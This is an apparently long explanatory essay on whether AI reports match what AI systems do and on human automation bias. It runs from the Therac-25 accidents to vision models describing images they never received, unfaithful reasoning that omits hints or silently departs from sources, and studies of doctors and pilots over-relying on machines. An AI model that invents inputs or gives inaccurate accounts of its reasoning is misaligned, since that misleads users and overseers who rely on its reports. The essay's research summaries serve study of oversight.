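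In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and it stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It also compares actions with the request. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check stopped the agent from assigning a role with full administrative control. The wording of that request was enough to show the mismatch. But when someone says "next Thursday" and means the 15th, the check has no more information about the intended date than the agent does, so the user still has to find the wrong date in the plan.

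## Whether the report matches what the system acts on

A user can catch a wrong date in a plan only if the plan shows the date the agent will use. Whether it does depends on how the software produces the report.

A system can take its report directly from the interpretation that drives the action. For example, a few lines of code can copy the date from the calendar command onto the screen, so if the command has the wrong date, the screen shows it too. If the system instead generates the report separately, from the same input or after the action, the screen could show 15 October while the calendar receives 8 October.

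Suppose the step that sets the calendar date and the step that writes the report each get the date wrong in 10 of 100 requests, independently of each other. Of the 10 requests where the calendar receives the wrong date, the screen shows the right one in 9, so the user has no reason to object. That makes *r*, the chance that the report shows a misreading, 0.1. Making the report step more accurate would lower *r* further. If it erred once in 100 requests, *r* would fall to 0.01, because the screen would nearly always show the date the user wanted, whatever the calendar received. In practice the two steps may share a model and make the same mistakes, which raises *r*, but a designer can't count on that.

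A report generated directly from the system's interpretation is guaranteed to show a misreading only if three conditions hold. The report must include the detail the system got wrong, and putting the interpretation into words must not hide the error, as a back-translation can. The system must also act on that same interpretation, which a radiation machine of the 1980s failed to do.

### The Therac-25: a corrected entry and an uncorrected beam

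The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct two fatal overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator entering a prescription for electron treatment typed "x" for X-ray out of habit. She noticed the slip, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e", then pressed return to keep the other values. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

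The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Its display showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units requested, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. Later simulations indicated that the patient may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died on 1 May.

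The screen showed exactly the prescription she intended. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from a description that the manufacturer, AECL, gave to the US medical regulator, the FDA, and they warn that it leaves some questions open. Simplified, the sequence was this:

1. The operator enters "x" and reaches the bottom of the screen. A keyboard program stores the mode and energy in a shared variable and marks data entry as complete.
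2. A second program reads one part of that variable, looks up the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about 8 seconds.
3. The second program is supposed to watch for edits while it sets the magnets. After the first of several short delays it clears the flag that makes it look, so it ignores every later edit.
4. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds are up. The keyboard program updates the screen and the shared variable.
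5. A third program reads a different part of the variable and moves the turntable, which holds equipment in the path of the beam, to the position for electrons.
6. The second program finishes with the magnets, finds data entry marked as complete and moves on. It never looks up the settings again.

The screen, the shared variable and the turntable now all matched electron treatment, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays, which require a much stronger beam. The software appears to have had no check for such a mismatch. The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The hospital's physicist had to practise before he could reproduce it, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist told him to type quickly.

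The word "verified" offered no protection because, according to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, it meant only that the values set by hand in the treatment room, such as the size of the treatment field, matched those entered at the console. Operators had complained about the typing, so AECL let them copy the treatment data with the return key, which made a mismatch very unlikely.

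The dose display was wrong for a different reason. It showed a measurement, but the radiation had overwhelmed the measuring instruments. A separate software fault caused another overdose at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Leveson and Turner write that the console there showed a total of 7 rads after two exposures that may have delivered 8,000 to 10,000.

For the error at Tyler, *r* was zero. The operator could have studied the screen at length without finding anything wrong. Connecting the screen more closely to the software might not have helped either, since the shared variable also held the corrected mode. A faithful display would have had to show the settings that the second program sent to the hardware.

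AECL's repairs included a circuit that shuts off the beam independently of the software when it detects too strong a pulse. The earlier Therac-20 had the same software fault but also had independent protective circuits. When students at the University of Chicago trained on one, the fault blew fuses but injured nobody. The comparison supports Leveson and Turner's argument that fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe.

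### Models that describe images they never received

The Therac-25 had settings that a display could have shown, but a large language model's interpretation is spread over many thousands of internal values, and no single value holds "the date" or "the image". When someone asks the model what it received, it generates the reply in the same way as any other text. It can therefore describe an input it never received, which ELIZA could not do because it only rearranged words the user had typed.

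In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them to AI models without any image. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged every reply. A reply counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

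On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60 per cent of the questions. The rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on the same nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

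Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images, but this appears to be their own reading of the outputs, not a blind comparison. The rates are also probably somewhat too high, because the judge looked only for a caveat. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model, and human labellers agreed with only 48 per cent of the mirages it flagged. Their test used blank and mismatched images, though, so that figure does not carry over directly.

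The models behaved better in the companies' own chat products than through the interfaces that programmers use, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed the advantage. Software that passes images between programs may include such a line even when the image failed to upload. Asadi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a similar line but no image, and asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses.

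Checking whether a model's answer is correct does not show whether the model used the image. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy after the researchers removed the images. Many of the questions evidently contain enough information for a good guess, and the model then describes an image that would justify that guess.

### Detecting the problem inside the model

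If an image is attached, a reader cannot tell from the reply whether the model used it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the internal values of two open models. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply to the attached image as mirage-like if the two answers matched and the wording was similar, and as genuine if the model objected when the image was missing. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the internal values.

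To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic or style, Ben-Levi and colleagues trained them on pairs of near-identical questions about the same image, one with each label. Probes that used only internal values from the run with the image were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time at the main site the researchers examined, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Probes that used the change in internal values when the image was added were right 71 to 97 per cent of the time.

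The higher figures are less impressive than they look because the labels came from comparing replies with and without the image, so a probe given both runs has information close to the label it must predict. Such a probe also requires running the model twice. The labels are only approximate, since a model may use the image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

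### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way these models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer *A*, given a question *Q* and an image *V*. The best possible model that reads the image has an average loss of H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both are known. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(*A* | *Q*). The difference between them is

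H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this is close to zero, and training barely distinguishes a model that looks from one that doesn't. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns what to do with them. When the researchers gave one model further training on valid images only, its mirage rate rose from 45 to 96 per cent.

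Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the model to pick out the correct image for a question from among incorrect ones. The second pairs every training question with four images: the correct one, a blank, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learns to answer when given the correct image and decline otherwise. On questions held back for testing, this reduced the mirage rate for all ten models they tried, from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent.

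The next table gives the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs. The first three rows show how often the model answered as if the image supported the question.

| Image supplied | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
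| Correct | Wrongly refused | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The most persistent error is also a realistic one, since a hospital is more likely to mix up two patients' chest X-rays than to submit a blank picture. The share of valid images refused is also hard to predict, as it ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent across four runs that differed only in their random seed. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9 per cent but the model refused 44.3 per cent of valid images.

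Designers can adjust this balance afterwards. For one run, Ahmed and colleagues made refusal less likely, which cut wrongful refusals from 29 to 10 per cent, with a mirage rate of about 10 per cent. Instructing the untrained model to decline unsupported questions gave a mirage rate of 7 per cent but made it refuse 38 per cent of valid images.

### Does stated reasoning mention what changed the answer?

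Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may read it as an account of what the model took from the input. Researchers test such accounts by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". The model answers a question about Jordan, then answers it again after the researchers insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the word if the answer changes, because the word probably caused the change, and should not credit it if the answer stays the same.

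The method needs no access to the model's internal values. However, it tests only the cue the researchers added, and an explanation that mentions the cue can still misdescribe its effect.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with one of six kinds of hint added, such as an answer suggested by the user. It measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint when the hint had changed its answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues that used the same kinds of hint and found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, both since replaced by newer models.

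These rates depend partly on how they are measured. Young had earlier applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 replies and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The answer a user sees is often less complete than the model's reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but in only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the same data and found that the two texts diverged in 55.4 per cent of the cases where the model gave the answer the hint pointed to. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which acknowledged the hint most often in its reasoning, the figure was 92.5 per cent.

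Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a person who reads only the answer will usually not learn that the hint mattered.

A model's reasoning can also discuss an input at length and still misrepresent what the model did with it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source document when they have reason to object to it. In 65.1 per cent of the reasoning texts from a Claude Sonnet model, the model argued that it should depart from the source, for instance because the source was misinformation, and then did so. An attentive reader can at least question that argument, but GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from the document without saying so.

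A model asked afterwards which inputs it used could describe an answer it never gave, so *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asks for the answer and the self-report in one reply. The prompt includes the warning that "describing an input is not the same as using it". The model also has to name the answer it would have given without the image or the text, which the researchers can compare with its real answer when they remove that input.

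Some evidence suggests that models can develop accurate self-reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make decisions according to certain preferences, then asked them in a separate conversation what those preferences were. Accurate reports emerged even without training for them, but much later than the behaviour, so for a time the models acted consistently on preferences they described wrongly. The paper also proposes a test of whether the report and the behaviour share an internal mechanism, which is like checking whether a display reads the variable the system acts on.

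### Building reports that are harder to get wrong

Designers can avoid many of these problems by having ordinary software produce the report. The most direct way is to generate it from the command that the system will execute, as Tian and colleagues did for database queries. Young describes a related method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The program is then a faithful account of how the answer was produced, though Young notes that the method fails for open-ended questions that can't be expressed in code.

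The software must also run exactly the command it displayed. If another program can alter the command after the user approves it, the system may act on something other than what it showed, as the Therac-25 did. Even an accurate display can be uninformative. An agent may display "Run cleanup script" and do exactly that, but the message doesn't tell the user which files the script deletes.

When the input is a document, the model can quote the passage it relied on, and a program can search the document for those exact words. If the search fails, the interface can flag the quotation or withhold it. This catches invented text reliably if the program tolerates differences in spacing and line breaks. A match does not show that the passage influenced the answer, or that the next sentence doesn't contradict it. Images have no words to search for, so the nearest equivalent is to show the part of the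 picture the model refers to and let the user judge.

A third measure is a list of the files or pages the system opened, taken from the software's own log. A line such as "Images received: 0" above a description of a chest X-ray would expose a mirage immediately. The count has to come from the program that delivers the files to the model. If it comes from the form where the user attached them, it will read "1" even when the upload failed, and in Asadi and colleagues' tests a false count like this made mirages more common. A small copy of each image would help with mix-ups, because the trained model still missed about a quarter of same-kind mismatches and a doctor might recognise that a scan belongs to the wrong patient.

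Such a log records what reached the model but doesn't show whether the model used it. A report may list a 90-page contract even though the answer came from the first page or from general knowledge. To test for use, the system can run the request again without the file and compare the answers. Asadi and colleagues cite their own companion study, in which checks of this kind reduced mirages to zero in a system for reading heart scans without lowering its accuracy. The extra runs take time and cost money, and matching answers are ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the file or the file may have confirmed the obvious answer.

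## Automation bias: why people accept a wrong report

A report that plainly shows a misreading does no good if the reader approves it anyway. In the small model, *d* is the chance that the reader notices a misreading the report shows. It was about 0.6 for air traffic controllers listening to readbacks, but only 0.14 for the testers who saw a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Research on automation bias helps explain why *d* can be so low, though most of it concerns machines that give advice or raise alarms, whose output people cannot simply compare with their own request.

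### Errors of commission and omission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following an automated cue without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

A single AI-written medical note can cause errors of both commission and omission. A doctor who signs a draft listing a symptom that the patient denied makes an error of commission. If the draft also leaves out an allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, that is an error of omission.

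### Students with a fallible aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an aid. Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

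The students' most demanding task was to follow a moving target with a joystick. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. For half the students, an on-screen aid announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

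Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 of them (3 per cent). (The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 per cent, but the reported average implies 59 per cent.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

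Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Overestimating the aid can't explain the errors, because students believed on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent.

### Professional pilots

Mosier, Skitka and Heers published a similar study of airline pilots in 1998. The pilots flew simulated routes in a cockpit with computer displays, and missed about 55 per cent of the failures that the automation did not announce. When a false warning of an engine fire appeared, they all shut down the engine. Yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such a warning by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down.

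When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" supporting cues that had not been there. People who say they checked may therefore be sincere but wrong, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which developers say they read permission prompts carefully.

The study had no group flying without automation, so it can't show how many failures the pilots would have missed without it. The student experiment makes that comparison, but its participants had no flying experience. The false fire warning was also a single event, and many pilots would rather shut down a healthy engine than leave a burning one running.

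### Why attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Earlier writers had mostly treated complacency as a failure to monitor a machine and automation bias as a failure in making decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Someone with several things to do will take attention away from the task a machine seems to be handling. If the machine then fails to report a problem, the person misses it, and if it gives a wrong instruction, the person may follow it without checking.

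A person who looks at the right instrument may still discount the contradictory evidence it shows, or fail to take it in. A pop-up that forces someone to open a report therefore does not guarantee that they will catch an error in it.

Complacency appears mainly when people are doing other tasks at the same time. It is worse when the machine is highly reliable and when its reliability stays constant. Experience with a good system strengthens complacency, because someone who skips a check usually finds that nothing goes wrong and is more likely to skip the next one. Noticing a failure interrupts this process, but trust then gradually recovers.

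Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey cite, pilots detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups became complacent. In another, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had monitored the traffic without it.

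Instructing users has similarly limited effects. In a second experiment in the NASA report, Skitka tested 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and a second was told that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, and only the third did significantly better than the others. Adding "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, nor did working with a partner. None of these measures significantly reduced errors of omission.

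### Why rare errors are the hardest to notice

The model treated *d* as fixed, but these findings suggest that it falls as the system improves. A reader who finds a mistake in every tenth report has a reason to keep checking. If only one report in a thousand contains a mistake, almost every check finds nothing, and the reader gets little practice at recognising mistakes.

Suppose a system misreads 10 of 100 requests, its reports show 80 per cent of the misreadings, and an alert reader notices and corrects 90 per cent of those. This leaves 2.8 misreadings uncorrected. A new version misreads only 4 in 100 and its reports show the same share of misreadings, but the reader has grown used to approving reports and now corrects just 10 per cent of the misreadings shown. This leaves 3.7 uncorrected, whereas the new version would have left fewer than the old one if the reader had still corrected more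 than about 38 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the effect of reliability may be smaller. Even when fewer errors remain in total, people are more likely to miss each one. Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline over a much shorter period, becoming less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the best recent evidence comes from doctors using large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers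 had added clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

Wrong advice still affected the doctors, even though they had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore ChatGPT. But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Cues about the accuracy of the advice raised scores by 7.6 percentage points, so at least some of the harm from wrong advice seems avoidable.

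Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did measure unaided performance. They asked 46 dermatology doctors multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, the doctors saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could then change their own. The published counts yield these accuracies:

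| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing it | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

Wrong advice therefore made the doctors miss about a third of the answers they would have got right on those questions. The questions that CORA got wrong were also harder for the doctors. A human check is less useful when people and machines tend to get the same cases wrong, and a high average accuracy for both can hide this overlap.

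No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering alone may account for part of the improvement. It is less likely to explain the drop when CORA was wrong.

The doctors also rated whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in citations that seem to support a wrong answer. The numbers are small, though, and some doctors may have judged the sources more generously because CORA had already persuaded them.

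An earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, found a larger effect with a simulated AI system for reading mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, who were less affected, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

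### Is it reasonable to follow a machine that is usually right?

Checking takes effort, and someone who skips it may be making a sensible choice. A check is worthwhile if the chance that the machine is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check finds the error and by the loss this prevents, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose a calendar assistant misreads one request in a hundred and each mistake takes half an hour to sort out. A check that catches half of the mistakes saves an average of nine seconds per request, so a user who spends ten seconds on each check loses time overall.

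The experiments partly support this argument. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it failed. If they had kept relying on it to the same extent, the aid would have stopped improving their overall results once it failed on about one event in five. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gained 104 right answers from correct advice and lost 17 to wrong advice.

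These totals treat every error as equally serious, but errors in an aircraft or a hospital rarely are. The effort of checking also explains only some of the students' behaviour. They had to watch all the instruments constantly to find an unannounced event, but they could check an instruction by glancing at one gauge or the map. If they had been saving effort sensibly, they should have made fewer errors of commission than of omission. Instead, they followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions and missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events.

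The effort of checking does seem to matter in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is understandable, but it means people check least where a mistake would be hardest to find later.

### Do people behave differently when the stakes are real?

Skitka's students took part for course credit, and Mosier's pilots flew in a simulator, where errors put nobody in danger. People may well be more careful at work. Mosier and colleagues tried to create some pressure by making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, although they may simply have been more conscientious.

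Some recent trials look more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested an AI system that helps pathologists diagnose lung disease. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and in 0.2 per cent a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting a wrong prediction. But these percentages include all the observations in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 1 per cent of observations, one in five of its wrong predictions did harm. If it was wrong in 5 per cent, one in 25 did.

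*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real care. The researchers compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. However, the result would be the same if doctors ignored the chatbot or if it mostly agreed with them. The trial does not show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

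People doing real work are not always vigilant enough either, even when the stakes are high. The controllers who missed two in five readback errors were directing real aircraft, and the crew of the Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system on a real voyage until the ship ran aground. These cases can't show how common the problem is.

### Rejecting advice that is right

People also lose accuracy by ignoring a machine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors a set of cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, and others may never have received it because they asked the model poor questions.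 GPT-4 is now an old model, though *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors without it, but again did not outperform the AI alone.

Chanda and colleagues measured this more directly. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor kept the wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48. The rates are similar, at about 36 and 35 per cent, but CORA was right in far more of these disagreements, so relying on it too little led to more wrong answers than relying on it too much. Telling these doctors to trust CORA less in general could easily have made them less accurate.

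Over-reliance can still cause harm. A wrong answer that the doctor would have given anyway is a missed opportunity, but wrong advice can harm a patient whom the doctor would otherwise have treated correctly.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name in Article 14, which deals with human oversight. The article applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in certain medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

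- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but does not limit how many wrong outputs an overseer may accept. Skitka's second experiment suggests that awareness might help only partly. Students who had learned about the errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

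Being able to override a system also achieves little if people don't do it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe a research tool they built that requires human approval at several stages. After using it for a short time, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The study did not measure how carefully they actually checked.

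Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but the pairs shared a screen, and one partner also had arithmetic to do. If two people must each confirm a match separately, it should be harder for either to skip the check by assuming that the other has done it.

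The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

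## Whether more information about the system produces calibrated reliance

Article 14 relies on the idea that people who understand a system's abilities and limits will oversee it better. Designers rely on the same idea when they add reasons, forecasts or confidence scores to a system's output. The extra information might help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, or it might just make them accept more of both. To tell which, researchers have to count how often people accept wrong advice separately from how often they reject correct advice.

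### Measuring both kinds of mistake

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. In an invented example, four people each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Each decision has only two options, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| Person | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
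|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 5% | 20% | 92 |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68 |
| Cara | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Dev | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68% | 20% | 20% | 80 |

How often a user agrees with a system can be a misleading measure of reliance. Ana and Ben each accept four recommendations in five, which matches the system's accuracy. But Ben accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so he would make more correct decisions by accepting them all. The overall accuracy of users' decisions can be just as misleading. Cara and Dev make the same number of correct decisions, but Cara accepts five times as many wrong recommendations. If the advice concerns drug doses, that difference could matter more than the total number they get right.

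If people reject every misreading they notice, the small model's *d* equals one minus their over-reliance rate on the misreadings a report shows. Someone who rejected everything would therefore have a perfect *d* of 1.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons why these rates might change. Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

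*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The first quantity, *d′*, measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and for Ben it is zero. It is unrelated to the *d* of the small model. The second, *c*, measures someone's tendency to accept or reject advice, and it is negative for people inclined to accept.

Suppose a user accepts 90 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice, and a stern warning about AI errors lowers these figures to 74 and 26 per cent. Over-reliance has almost halved, but the user is no better at telling right advice from wrong, since *d′* is about 1.3 both before and after the warning. The user has only become more suspicious, with *c* rising from −0.64 to 0.

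Whether suspicion helps depends on how often the system is wrong. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, the warning reduces the user's correct decisions from 82 to 74. If only 50 are right, it increases them from 70 to 74. A user who could reject 74 per cent of wrong advice and still accept 90 per cent of right advice would do better in both situations, but this would require a *d′* of about 1.9.

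### Why a trust questionnaire does not measure reliance

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people how much they trusted an automated aid and also counted their mistakes. Participants judged whether an image contained slightly more blue or more orange, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer.

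Average trust, measured by questionnaire, did not change significantly in either group. Reliance tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Someone with only the questionnaire results would have concluded that the aid's accuracy did not affect people.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), participants also learned the right answer after every image, but their trust did not follow the aid's accuracy. Those who began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even when it had become no better than chance.

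The mismatch can also go the other way, with trust changing more than reliance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as it affected reliance. Across the studies, people who trusted automation more did not rely on it significantly more. One reason may be that reliance also depends on how well people can do the task without the aid. Someone who can barely see which colour is more common may follow an aid they distrust because their own guess is no better.

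### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Many transparency experiments use a model that J. Y. C. Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model divides information about a system into three levels. For the calendar request, they might look like this:

- Level 1, what the system is doing or proposes to do: "Move Budget review to Thursday 8 October, 15:00"
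- Level 2, why: "You asked for next Thursday, and everyone is free then"
- Level 3, what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is: "Dana will probably accept"

Displays at a higher level normally include the information from the levels below.

A report of understanding belongs mainly to Level 1, where a speaker who meant 15 October can find the error. The forecast about Dana would not help with this. The reason given at Level 2 could help or mislead the speaker, because its first half shows how the system chose the date, but its second half makes the wrong date look well considered.

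### Choosing a vehicle with a fallible aid

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have tested these levels repeatedly with one task, in which a participant chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and the weight of each score depends on the mission. Rain and other conditions on the route can change the scores. An automated aid recommends a vehicle, and the participant accepts the recommendation or chooses the other vehicle.

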